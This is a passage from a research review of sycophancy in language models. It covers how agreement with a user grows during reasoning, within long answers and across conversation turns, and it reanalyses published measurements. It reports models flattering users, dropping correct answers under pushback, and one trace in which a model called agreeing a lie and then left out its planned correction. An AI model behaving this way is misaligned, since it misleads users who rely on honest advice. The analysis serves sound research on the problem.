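Reasoning reduced agreement in five models and doubled it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the suggestion came from a Stanford professor, Claude's rate of agreement also rose, from 16.0% to 25.1%.

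Better thinking accounts for only part of the reduction. After reasoning, the Llama model picked an option that was neither its own earlier choice nor the suggested one in 31–37% of cases, up from about 4% when it answered at once. Feng and colleagues also found that the instruction to think step by step weakened the models' lean toward the suggestion before they wrote anything, so some of the reduction comes from the prompt.

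The researchers sort responses into four types. A model may side with the suggestion both times, only when it answers at once, only after reasoning, or never. The second and third types show where reasoning changed the outcome, and adding up their counts for all six models gives this:

| Question and source of the suggestion | Reasoning removed agreement | Reasoning introduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer exists, user | 923 | 444 |
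| Correct answer exists, professor | 1,610 | 347 |
| No correct answer, user | 1,705 | 1,834 |
| No correct answer, professor | 4,229 | 551 |

The benefit of reasoning disappears in the third row, the case most like a user asking for advice about a plan they like. Much of this comes from Claude, for which reasoning introduced agreement in 615 cases and removed it in 7. Across the other models, reasoning removed agreement in 1,698 cases and introduced it in 1,219. GPT-3.5 and Gemma also sided with the user more often after reasoning on these questions. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since both sides of a dilemma can be reasonable.

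### Sorting traces by how they end

For each of the four types of response, Feng and colleagues averaged the lean at each of their ten points in the reasoning. The average moved steadily toward the user in responses that ended in agreement and away from the user in those that reasoning had corrected. It stayed level in responses that never agreed. The researchers conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and that the input does not fix it in advance.

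Sorting by outcome can create such curves out of nothing. Imagine a score that starts at zero and moves one point up or down at each of ten steps, depending on the toss of a fair coin. It has no tendency to go either way. But take only the runs that finish below zero, and their average final score is −3.3, with an average of −1.6 at the halfway point. The general rule for a random walk X that starts at zero and ends at x after T steps is

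E[X_t | X_T = x] = (t / T) × x

On average, the runs in each group head in a straight line for the result that put them there.

The same thing can happen in responses that agreed with the suggestion both with and without reasoning. Their curve can move further toward the user's side even though it already starts there. For example, if the coin-toss score starts at −1 and only runs that finish below zero count, the average final score is about −3, because the runs that drifted upward have dropped out. The flat curve for responses that never agreed doesn't settle the matter either, since those responses may have started so far from the user's side that few others like them ever crossed over.

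How much of the movement comes from sorting traces by their final answer depends on how much the lean varies within a trace, relative to its starting distance from zero. The sorted averages don't show this. A fairer test would average the lean over all traces, whatever their final answer, and compare the result with the average for traces from a prompt without a suggestion.

For Duszenko's measure, selection is an even bigger problem. The accuracy of continuations after k sentences already averages over every sentence the model might write next:

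acc(k) = E[acc(k + 1)]

Average accuracy measured this way can't rise or fall across all the traces a model could write. If the 509 traces are a fair sample, their average starts and finishes near 80%, with 408 traces rising to 100% and 101 falling to zero. The average declines only if the 101 are considered alone. Accuracy measured with forced answers can rise or fall on average, because a model that has to answer early may choose differently than it would after finishing its reasoning.

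*Thought Branches* avoids part of the problem by moving text from one prompt to another. The researchers chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's hint made a 14-billion-parameter model at least 10 points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took one reasoning trace that ended with the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, and let the model finish 100 times from each point. The hinted answer became more common as the pasted text got longer, usually without a sudden jump.

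This shows that the reasoning text can carry a hint's influence after the hint is removed. It doesn't show how much of the slope the hint caused, because the researchers again selected traces by their final answers. A trace that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would also make that answer more common as more of the trace was included. Comparing the two kinds of trace would separate the effects. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second look, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. That result covers the full set of traces, so it doesn't depend on the selection. Fewer second looks would let small biases survive, which fits the idea that agreement accumulates.

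### When the answer departs from the reasoning

In some responses, nearly all the change comes at the end. Feng and colleagues looked for flaws in the reasoning of responses that sided with the suggestion. On questions with a correct answer, the most common flaw was inconsistency, in which the reasoning supports a different answer, or none, but the last line gives the suggested one.

On questions without a correct answer, the most common flaw was one-sidedness. In one example, a novelist feels guilty about enjoying the torture scenes he writes, and the user thinks he should stop. Qwen lists five considerations, most of which favour stopping, and agrees. A response like this can favour the user's view from its first point, so the text shows little drift. The labels also warrant some caution because three PhD students developed the categories under instructions to find the "pivot point" in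 each trace, which assumes there is one, and GPT-4o then labelled the remaining traces.

A larger model's reasoning can also differ from its answer. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) had Qwen3-32B answer questions and then face eight rounds of pushback, so their evidence concerns repeated turns. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, when the model first switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its reasoning trace still reached the right answer about half the time (34 of 67 cases and 20 of 40). In one case, the user asked "Are you sure?" about where tonsillar tissue is found. The trace worked through the options again and correctly settled on C, but the reply gave D.

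A Gemma model that wrote its reasoning in the reply itself did this in only about a fifth of 30 cases. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whether a model has a separate reasoning trace, but 30 cases from one model are weak evidence for that.

*Talked Out of the Truth* tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions about images and found almost no such splits. When one of these models gave the user's wrong answer, its reasoning was free of sycophancy in at most 3% of cases. Part of the difference from Li and colleagues' results may come from how the traces were judged. Li and colleagues gave their judge only the trace and asked which option it reached. The image study also gave its judges the final answer, and it counted any concession to the user's claim as sycophantic reasoning. A trace that contained a concession but still reached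 the right option would therefore count as sycophantic only in the image study.

The image study also classified the first sycophantic sentence by type. On questions about clock faces, that sentence described the image in 86–100% of cases, depending on the model, so the models changed what they reported seeing before they changed any inference. On questions about social stereotypes, it usually acknowledged the user's belief. These labels are unreliable, with agreement between 0.28 and 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also show only the sentence's type, not its position, although a description of the image would normally come early.

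The study found no consistent relationship between the length of the reasoning and how often the answer was sycophantic. If every sentence added a little agreement, longer reasoning should lead to sycophantic answers more often. The result is only weak evidence against this kind of buildup, because longer reasoning may also contain more checking.

### An opinion can act before any reasoning

A user's opinion can change a model's answer even when the model doesn't reason first. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, ended each prompt with "I believe the answer is (", so the next token was the answer. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on science questions that the models answered correctly without an opinion in the prompt but got wrong when the user stated a wrong one.

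To find out where the opinion took effect, they ran each question with and without it. They then took the activations at the last token of the prompt from the run without the opinion and copied them into the run with it, one layer at a time. For each layer l, they calculated how much of the original preference returned:

recovery(l) = (Δ_patched(l) − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

Here Δ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the user's answer. A recovery of 0 means that copying the layer changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference.

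In the Llama model, recovery began to rise around layer 12. For comparison, the researchers swapped the letters of two options without stating an opinion, which changes the correct letter. In that test, recovery stayed near zero until layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the answer does, and it biases the retrieval that follows.

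A small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carries much of this signal. Mostly the same heads were involved when the user described the answer without naming it, for instance by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a largely different set was involved, and some of those heads appear to suppress the model's original answer.

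The finding that the opinion registers early is compatible with agreement growing during reasoning. "Early" refers to layers in the processing of a single token, and these prompts leave no room for a reasoning trace. Chen and colleagues also kept only questions on which the model's answer followed the opinion. Their experiment shows that a stated opinion can be enough to change an answer, but not what reasoning would do next. Feng and colleagues likewise found a lean toward the suggestion before the first word of the response. The two studies are consistent if the prompt creates a lean that reasoning then strengthens, weakens or removes.

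The user's opinion also stays in the model's input while it reasons, so it could influence the final answer directly, regardless of the reasoning. *Talked Out of the Truth* tests this on questions where a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure in the study. The researchers replaced the sycophantic reasoning with the correct reasoning that the same model had written without pressure, left the user's claim in the prompt, and asked for only the answer. The answers became correct again on 79.2% of the mathematics problems, but on only 31.4% of the yes-or-no questions about pathology images.

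So correct reasoning usually protected an answer that followed from a calculation, but it often failed to protect a direct judgement. The hot-sauce plan involves both a calculation, the $25 loss per customer, and a judgement, whether to leave a job. If advice works the same way, a model could get the arithmetic right, keep track of it, and still be swayed by the user's hopes in its recommendation.

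### Small models and lettered answers

Nearly all the measurements taken at successive positions in a response come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, whose activations researchers can read and which are practical to resample thousands of times. These measurements can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is in the assistants people use. The results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet show that a pattern in small models may not hold in other models. The newer models in the image study still gave the user's wrong answer in 17% to 60% of single-turn tests, but that study sorted the sentences in their reasoning by type and didn't track how the lean toward the user's answer changed from one sentence to the next.

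With multiple-choice questions, researchers can confirm that a model knew the right answer and measure how strongly it favours each option. But these questions also make changes look more sudden than they are. If the probability a model gives the correct option drops from 51% to 49%, its answer can flip, while a drop from 95% to 55% leaves the answer the same. In a written assessment, that larger drop might show up as a weaker warning or an extra compliment.

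A multiple-choice answer can't show these milder kinds of agreement. The hot-sauce reply can state the $25 loss correctly but still play it down, obscure it with praise or leave it out of the final recommendation.

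## Does the visible text of a long answer drift toward the user?

No published study appears to have measured how agreement, hedging or praise changes between the opening and the ending of ordinary advice, an essay or comments on someone's writing. Researchers have followed a model's lean through its reasoning traces and scored whole answers for agreement and praise. The closest evidence on how prose changes from beginning to end concerns accuracy. Models tend to make more mistakes late in long summaries, biographies and image descriptions. That suggests one way an answer could become more agreeable as it goes on, but it doesn't show that answers do.

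### Sentence scores without positions

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, came closest to a direct measurement. They split each response into sentences and had a model label every sentence for whether it praised the user, what it praised (the person, the effort or the result) and how strongly, on a scale m from 0 to 1. For each target t, they added up the scores:

P_t(r) = Σ_i 1[t_i = t] × m_i

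The term 1[t_i = t] equals 1 if sentence i praises target t and 0 otherwise. The researchers then subtracted the praise the user deserved, given the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability, and counted any remainder as excessive. GPT-5.4 praised users excessively in 15.1% of responses and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. On moral questions, GPT-5.4's rate was 53.9%. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message roughly doubled GPT-5.4's overall rate, from 7.1% to 15.2%. The hot-sauce user is asking the same kind of question.

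These figures can't show drift because they are sums, and a sum is the same in any order. The sum also grows with the length of the reply, though the praise a user deserves does not. A reply that scores 0.2 for mild praise in every fifth sentence totals 0.2 after five sentences and 1.0 after 25, so it could become "excessive" just by getting longer. Recording the position of each score would solve the first problem, and dividing the sum by the number of sentences would solve the second. Even then, the results would cover mostly short replies, and they would measure praise rather than agreement, which differ because a model can praise the sauce and still advise against the business.

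Other studies lose the order of the text at an earlier stage. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, a judge scores each whole answer 0 or 1 on each of three measures: emotional validation, indirect language and acceptance of the user's framing. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) reports praise in all 35 pieces of feedback it analysed, but not where the praise appeared. The annotators in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) gave each comment a single category. If a comment began with encouragement and then raised a problem, they filed it under the problem. That rule is sensible for counting corrections, but it discards the order of encouragement and criticism, which a study of drift would need.

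*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) compared positive feeling at different points in human and GPT-4 stories. Fortunes steadily fell in 14.6% of the human stories but only 1.3% of GPT-4's, and steadily rose in 4.4% of the human stories but 13.0% of GPT-4's. The gap between human and GPT-4 stories was wider from the midpoint to the ending. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a story has no user's opinion to agree with. Still, a model that tends to write happy endings in fiction might also end its advice on a hopeful note when the user has expressed no view, which is a good reason to include a control prompt with no user opinion.

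*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) roughly compares the effects of intervening at the prompt and during the response. The researchers instructed a 7-billion-parameter model to answer 300 questions either sycophantically or not, then shifted the internal activations of the sycophantic version toward those of the non-sycophantic one. Shifting them at the prompt closed 54.5% of the gap in judged sycophancy, shifting them during the response closed 21.0%, and doing both closed 74.9%, nearly the sum of the two. The two interventions used different directions and layers, as the researchers point out, so the difference in their effects can't be attributed to timing alone. The sycophancy also came from an explicit instruction, which presumably affects the model from the first word.

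### Errors that come late

The evidence on accuracy is much better. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarise long documents. They broke each summary into small factual claims and used another model to score, from 0 to 1, how well the source supported each claim. They then divided the summaries into five equal parts and subtracted the score of the last part from the average of the first four. The table shows results for Wikipedia texts of about 7,000 tokens.

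| Model and method | 1st fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Last | Drop at the end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Llama, summarising in chunks | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Llama, decoding adjusted to favour the source | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 15.8 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | −2.3 |

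The Llama summaries stay about equally accurate for the first four fifths of their length and then get worse. Mistral's don't, so the decline is not an inevitable result of writing at length. The adjusted decoding in the third row increased the drop by half because it made the earlier parts more accurate and left the ending unchanged, so greater measured drift doesn't always mean a worse ending. Similarly, a model that learned to object more firmly at the start could show more drift without becoming any more agreeable at the end.

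Some of the drop may come from the scoring. The method compares each claim with the source piece by piece and keeps the best match, so a closing sentence that correctly combines several parts of the source could score badly. Yang and colleagues found that scores for human-written news summaries recover toward the end, which suggests that the scoring isn't the whole explanation. They suspect that models come to rely on their own text at the expense of the source. The attention data are correlational and cover two models. In Llama, the final sentence of the summary received nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one, while in Mistral the three received similar amounts.

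For *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia and then Google. Accuracy fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500. If the first 100 words of a long biography are as accurate as a short biography, the other 400 are about 89.5% accurate. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses, accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

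The researchers' first candidate explanation was that errors lead to more errors. A false claim did make the next claim slightly more likely to be false, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the effect was gone by the claim after that. They also planted errors by altering a fact in the opening sentence, such as the subject's date of birth, and letting the model continue.

| Accuracy of the biography | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
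|---|---|---|---|
| Original opening | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| False opening | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The planted error barely lowered the accuracy of the rest. In the top row, much of the decline comes between the first sentence and the second. An opening that says who someone is and when they were born is easy to get right. Later sentences are, on average, only a little less accurate than the second.

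The next candidate was the amount of preceding text. GPT-4o wrote a section of varying length on a person's early life, then a 200-word section on their career. The career section was almost equally accurate after about 100 words of early life (92.50%) and after about 400 (92.26%).

The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of reliable facts. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split evenly between two, and combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics equally. Splitting the text between two topics raised accuracy by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For early life and career, accuracy rose from 86.02% to 88.27%. The total length was the same, so the likely reason is that the model had to go into more detail on a topic when it wrote about only one. The effect is small and comes from a single model, and the researchers inferred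 from the text that the model was running out of facts, but did not observe this inside the model.

The image descriptions studied by Zheng and colleagues fit the same explanation, since made-up objects appeared earlier when the prompt already described part of the image. When a model described one image in response to five different prompts, it often made up the same objects, and on average only about 30% of the made-up objects appeared in just one response. The model's guesses therefore seem to depend on the scene.

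Running out of facts is a weaker explanation for summaries, since a 7,000-token article still contains plenty of facts when the summary ends. The chunking result doesn't settle which explanation is right, because working in chunks gives the model both fresh material and less of its own text to read. Running out of facts may explain the pattern when the model writes from memory, and something closer to Yang and colleagues' account may explain it when the model writes from a source. An assessment of a business plan draws on both the model's memory and the plan itself.

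### From late errors to late agreement

Errors late in a reply don't necessarily favour the user. Some, like a wrong date of birth, favour nobody, and invented figures for the hot-sauce business could make it look worse as easily as better. Suppose that 5% of claims are false early in a reply and 10% are false near the end. If half of the errors help the user's case and half hurt it, they cancel out. Even if 80% help it, the surplus of helpful errors over harmful ones rises only from 3% of all claims to 6%. Turning an objection into a recommendation would take a much stronger bias or many more errors.

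Agreement also doesn't need errors. A fact-checker could score the hot-sauce reply as perfectly accurate from start to finish.

The planted-error experiment is the least applicable to agreement with the user. A wrong date of birth has little bearing on what someone did for a living, so there was little reason to expect it to affect the rest of the biography. A concession such as "advertising costs often fall once a brand is known" bears directly on whether to invest. A model could therefore ignore a false date and still build on a concession, but whether models do so needs separate evidence.

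An assessment may run out of objections, as a biography runs out of reliable facts, and fill the remaining space with encouragement and next steps. No study appears to have tested this hypothesis.

Some evidence suggests that models praise even users who have done almost nothing to deserve it. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's replies by how much praise the user deserved. Between the lowest and highest tenths, deserved praise rose about 200-fold, from 0.04 to 8.12, but actual praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. Suggested next steps can also favour the user, though less visibly. "Register the company and order the bottles" assumes that the decision to go ahead has already been made, whereas "spend $500 testing adverts before you resign" does not.

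*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) describes encouragement, validation and hedging that replace a correction. If an answer runs out of objections, the encouragement comes after the correction instead, which is less serious as long as the advice still follows from the correction. The scoring guide for *FIGS* has a useful test for telling these cases apart, which is whether deleting the strongest sentence in the user's favour would change what the user takes away. Deleting "go for it" from the hot-sauce reply would remove the recommendation to invest, while deleting "good luck with the labels" would change nothing.

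### Had the hot-sauce reply run out of objections?

The reply still had several objections left when it started conceding. It raises the $25 loss per customer in its first sentence and concedes in its second, without mentioning that at that rate the user's $60,000 would be gone after 2,400 customers. Advertising costs would have to fall by more than a third, from $70 to below $45 per customer, before the business stopped losing money on each one. The user would also have no salary in the meantime, and warm reviews from friends are poor evidence that strangers will pay. Since these objections were still available, something other than running out of them must explain why the reply stopped objecting so early.

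The hypothesis fits a longer reply better. Suppose the user asks for 600 words and the model covers all of these points in the first 250. It might then suggest flavours, packaging and a launch date, and by the end the reply would read like a plan for the business it had advised against at the start.

Comparing replies of different lengths could help identify the cause. If a model turns encouraging because it runs out of objections after six sentences, the turn should come around the seventh sentence in both a ten-sentence reply and a thirty-sentence one. If the cause is only the custom of closing warmly, the turn should come a sentence or two before the end of each reply. If each concession makes the next more likely, agreement should keep rising through the longer reply, with no particular turning point.

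Researchers could also adapt the biography experiment by asking for 400 words on the finances and, separately, 400 words on the market, then comparing these with replies that give each topic 200 words. If replies turn to encouragement because the model runs out of objections, the single-topic replies should contain more encouragement overall. Listing the known objections in the prompt, as Zheng and colleagues did with true descriptions, would be a less clean test, because a user who lists the problems may be inviting criticism or may be tired of hearing it.

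None of this explains why the model would fill the remaining space with text that favours this user. A model that had run out of objections could add generic caution instead, such as advice to see an accountant. The hypothesis explains sycophantic drift only if the user's hopes influence what the model adds, which a control prompt would help to test.

### When the criticism comes late

A longer answer may instead agree with the user less, because it has room to do the arithmetic as well as offer a compliment and a vague warning, which may be all that fits in two sentences. In the rewriting experiment by Bohacek and colleagues, the neutral answers were longer than both the most flattering and the most hostile ones.

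Feedback on writing often puts criticism late by convention. In *A Systemic Functional Linguistics Discourse Analysis of Learner-Centered, Generative AI Feedback*, Zapata, Tzirides and colleagues compared AI reviews of graduate students' work with a pattern earlier research had found in human instructors' comments. The instructors gave a general impression, restated the student's ideas, described strengths, identified weaknesses, suggested improvements and ended with an overall judgement. Reviews from a GPT-4 system with access to course-related writing contained all six steps. Reviews from a plain GPT-3 system contained only some of them, and these were disjointed. The analysis covers only 12 reviews by old models, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't establish how common it is.

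A review in this order might score 3, 3, 5, 1, 2 and 3 for agreement with the student's view that the essay is good. The first and last scores are the same, but the average falls from 3.7 in the first half to 2.0 in the second, and the score drops four points between the third step and the fourth. A researcher could therefore find drift toward the student, drift away from the student or no drift, depending on which steps they compare.

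The shift from praise to criticism can happen within a single sentence. Zapata and colleagues describe sentences in the GPT-4 reviews that begin with what an essay does effectively and end with what it lacks. A judge that scores whole sentences would probably call them neutral, so the curve would show neither the praise nor the criticism.

The hot-sauce assessment could follow the same order. It might begin with the quality of the sauce and the friends' enthusiasm, then cover the $25 loss and the 2,400 customers, and end by telling the user to keep the job until advertising costs less than $45 per customer. Agreement would fall throughout, and the user would get sound advice. A model might write half its replies this way, with agreement falling by three points. The other half might start with the loss and end with "go for it", with agreement rising by three. The average drift would then be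 zero, so a study would have to report how the changes vary between replies as well as their average.

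## Does agreement rise over the turns of a conversation?

The longer a user argues with a model, the more likely it is to have given in. But in a conversation, unlike in a single answer, the user keeps adding to the text. Agreement can rise over the turns because the user pushes back repeatedly. The hot-sauce user, for example, might meet an objection with "My friends all love it", then "You're being negative", then "I've already told my boss I'm leaving". Agreement can also rise as context builds up without any argument, such as over two weeks of friendly chat about the sauce, the job and the boss. A model could be vulnerable to one and not the other, so they need separate tests.

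### More turns mean more chances to give in

Most studies of pushback report the share of conversations in which the model has abandoned its original position by a given turn. That share can only rise or stay level, even if the model never becomes easier to persuade. Suppose a model has a constant 5% chance of giving in at each turn. The share of conversations in which it has done so after t turns is

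F(t) = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^t

which is 23% after 5 turns and 72% after 25. The model is exactly as firm at the last turn as at the first, and the user has simply had more attempts.

A better measure is the chance of giving in at turn t among the conversations in which the model has held out so far. If S(t) is the share still holding after turn t, that chance is

h(t) = (S(t−1) − S(t)) / S(t−1)

The pushback studies below report cumulative rates or averages instead, but two of them publish enough to work out h(t).

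Even h(t) can mislead, because the conversations that reach later turns are not a random sample. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of giving in per turn on half of the questions and a 2% chance on the other half. Its overall chance is 11% at the first turn but only 4% at the eleventh, even though the model hasn't become any firmer, because most of the conversations about the first kind of question have ended by then. This effect lowers h(t), so h(t) could fall even while the model is slowly becoming more likely to give in on any given question. A rising h(t) is much better evidence that the risk is higher at later turns, though the cause might be that the user's arguments are getting stronger.

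### Twenty-five turns with a stubborn user

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, ran the longest of these tests. A language model plays a user who is confidently wrong. After each reply, it picks one of 24 tactics (such as an appeal to popular belief) and writes a one-sentence challenge. Each challenge must make a new argument, and the simulated user may never concede. The tests use 100 questions that presuppose something false and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. A judge scores each reply from 4 (firmly holds the correct position) to 0 (collapse), and the conversation ends at the first collapse or after 25 turns. The standard for collapse is strict, since a reply must assert the false claim as a general truth.

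In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal and still fully maintained this at turn 9, but it gave in at turn 12. In its reasoning trace, the model described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply.

The table covers the questions with false presuppositions. The last five columns show the average chance per turn that the model collapses, among conversations where it hasn't already, calculated from the published cumulative rates. These columns exclude the few conversations in which the model's first reply didn't state the correct position.

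| Model | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 | Turns 2–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 6% | 6% | 3% | 2% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 12% | 8% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 8% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 15% | 32% | 11% | 6% | 0% |

The cumulative rates of giving in climb steeply, and Tang and colleagues rightly conclude that a five-turn test misses many failures. But in three of the four models, the chance of giving in at each turn is flat or falling from the start. Those models mostly give in early, and if they haven't done so by turn 15, they tend not to later.

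Gemini is the exception. Its chance of collapse doubled between turns 2–5 and turns 6–10. At the earlier rate, about 27 of the 49 surviving conversations would have collapsed in the second period, and 42 did. Sorting can't produce a rise like that. Something about the later turns was harder for Gemini, whether the pile of arguments, its own partial concessions, or the particular tactics the simulated user had moved on to. (After turn 10, only seven Gemini conversations remained, so its later figures mean little.)

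Results on the stereotype questions were similarly mixed. GPT-5.6 Terra never collapsed in the first five turns but did so in 10 of 100 conversations over the next five. For the other three commercial models, the chance of collapsing on a given turn was highest in the first four rounds of pushback, at 2% to 12%, and had dropped to about 1% or less after turn 10.

Tang and colleagues found that partial concessions, measured as falls in the 0-to-4 score, did not reliably predict a later collapse, as they should if agreement accumulated. Models that resisted well were also more likely to restate the correct position after dropping it. These findings are some of the most direct evidence against the idea that each concession leads to the next, at least across turns. Recovery might be rarer within a single answer, because no new message from the user prompts the model to reconsider.

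Repeated runs of the same question would be needed to tell whether the surviving conversations lasted because the model is reliable on those questions or by chance. SPINE ran each question once per model. *FIGS*, which also uses a simulated user, reran 100 of its sycophancy scenarios three times with each of three models. Only 49–62% of the scenarios got the same pass-or-fail verdict all three times, so chance has a large effect on the result of any one conversation.

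### The user's tactics matter as much as the turn count

The simulated user in SPINE adapts to what the model says, which makes it more effective than a script. Tang and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro against both this user and the fixed scripts from SYCON-Bench, a five-turn benchmark that Hong, Byun and colleagues published in 2025. By turn 5, the model had collapsed on 20% of questions under the scripts and 50% under adaptive pressure. Both figures include any questions the model already got wrong in its first reply, which account for 8 of the 50 percentage points in the adaptive test. Limiting the adaptive user to SYCON-Bench's four strategies lowered the collapse rate to 33%.

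Emotional appeals weakened the model's position most often. The score fell after 44.3% of them, compared with 20.0% of appeals to logic and 21.6% of plain challenges. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

SYCON-Bench records the turn at which a model first changes sides and how many times it changes. In its debate setting, the user repeats the same sentence of disagreement every round without giving a reason, so any change is suspicious. The count is misleading when the user does give a good reason, because it includes justified changes. *FIGS* applied SYCON-Bench's judge to 55 conversations in which the user presented valid new evidence and the model should have updated, and the judge recorded a flip in 25 of them.

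### Seven follow-ups to a multiple-choice question

*TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models on multiple-choice questions and followed up with one, three or seven challenges. Some challenges asked whether the model was sure, while others stated a wrong answer as fact or attributed it to other people. On one dataset, Claude Haiku's accuracy under negative feedback fell from 76.7% after the first follow-up to 30.2% after the seventh.

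A constant chance of losing a correct answer at each turn would explain the 46-point fall just as well as a rising one. If the model lost 14% of its remaining correct answers at each further turn, it would end up at the same 30%. Liu and colleagues also report that when Claude's first answer was correct, the rate at which it changed its answer stayed near 10% at each turn. This rate isn't quite h(t), because it includes conversations in which the answer had already changed, but it gives no sign that the model became easier to persuade.

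Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy appears to level off under negative feedback. It fell from 29.3% after one follow-up to 6.0% after three and 5.1% after seven. The questions had ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. Accuracy leveled off because the model had almost no correct answers left to lose by the third follow-up, not because it became more resistant to the feedback.

### Four escalating challenges to a diagnosis

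*The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo et al., 2026) tests ten models on medical questions with four challenges in a fixed order. The user first expresses mild confusion, then reasserts a misconception, then offers a personal counterexample, and finally doubts whether an AI can be trusted. The paper's Resistance metric is the share of cases in which the model has not yet flipped. This is the S(t) needed to calculate the chance of flipping at each turn. The table shows that chance for four of the models on 897 case reports that call for a diagnosis.

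| Chance of flipping, if not flipped yet | Mild confusion | Reassertion | Personal counterexample | Open skepticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 42% | 25% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% | 16% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 2% | 5% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3% | 3% | 11% | 3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped in more than half of the cases as soon as the user sounded confused. Its chance of flipping then fell at every step even as the pressure rose, apparently because the diagnoses it would give up easily had already flipped. Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable mainly to the personal counterexample. That counterexample always came in the third turn, so either its content or its timing could explain why Gemini's flipping peaked there, but the drop at the fourth turn makes the content the more likely cause.

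Kim and colleagues count any change of answer as a flip, whether the first answer was right or wrong. On a second set of questions, with the options yes, no and maybe, OpenAI's models changed 88–98% of their correct answers and only 68–87% of their wrong ones. In TRUTH DECAY, however, Claude changed wrong answers far more often than correct ones. One possible reason for the difference is that models in the medical study tended to choose "maybe" and keep it, so if many of the wrong answers were "maybe", they would have been the hardest to change.

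In the study, all the models, including the firmest, used phrases such as "You raise a valid point". Gemini models tended to follow them with "but" and a restatement of their position, while Claude models tended to follow them with "and" and often ended up dropping theirs. The hot-sauce reply fits the second pattern. Its remark that advertising costs often fall would have done little harm if the next words had been "but yours would have to fall by more than a third". This comparison comes from reading examples, and nobody has yet shown that making a model write "Yes, but" keeps it from dropping its position.

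### Late failures in ordinary-looking conversations

The conversations in *FIGS* are closer to everyday use than 25 turns of questions about traffic lights. A simulated user brings a work dispute or a family quarrel, mentions how they feel, and presses for a favourable draft or verdict over five messages. The benchmark scores sycophancy separately from empathy, so a model that doesn't agree with the user can still fail on empathy by lecturing them coldly. If a user's friends mocked them for believing the earth is flat, the model can say that the humiliation must have hurt and also that the earth is round.

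Eight recent models failed on sycophancy in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the scenarios designed to test it. For each failure, the judge quotes the sentence that shows it most clearly. The share of these sentences rises with each reply, from 6% in the first to 17%, 20%, 26% and then 31% in the fifth. Later failures are also more serious. Among failures in the first reply, 14% change or dominate what the user takes away, compared with 28–31% in the third to fifth replies.

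*FIGS* interprets this as sycophancy accumulating over the conversation, but much of the pattern comes from the design. The user's plan spreads the pressure over five messages, and a model can't retreat from a position before it has taken one. Of the failures to resist pressure, 2% are counted in the first reply and 33% in the last. Failures of first judgement, in which the model sides with the user from the outset, don't require earlier pressure, and they are spread much more evenly across the five replies (17%, 18%, 16%, 21% and 28%). The quoted sentence is also the clearest failure, not necessarily the first. If a model makes a small concession in its second reply and repeats it more boldly in its fifth, the failure is counted in the fifth.

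A system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first cut their sycophancy rates by 24 to 57 percentage points. The remaining failures occurred at almost the same points in the conversation as before, with 6% in the first reply and 33% in the last. The prompt also made some models much less empathetic. In the scenarios that test empathy, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

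### Does having answered already protect the model?

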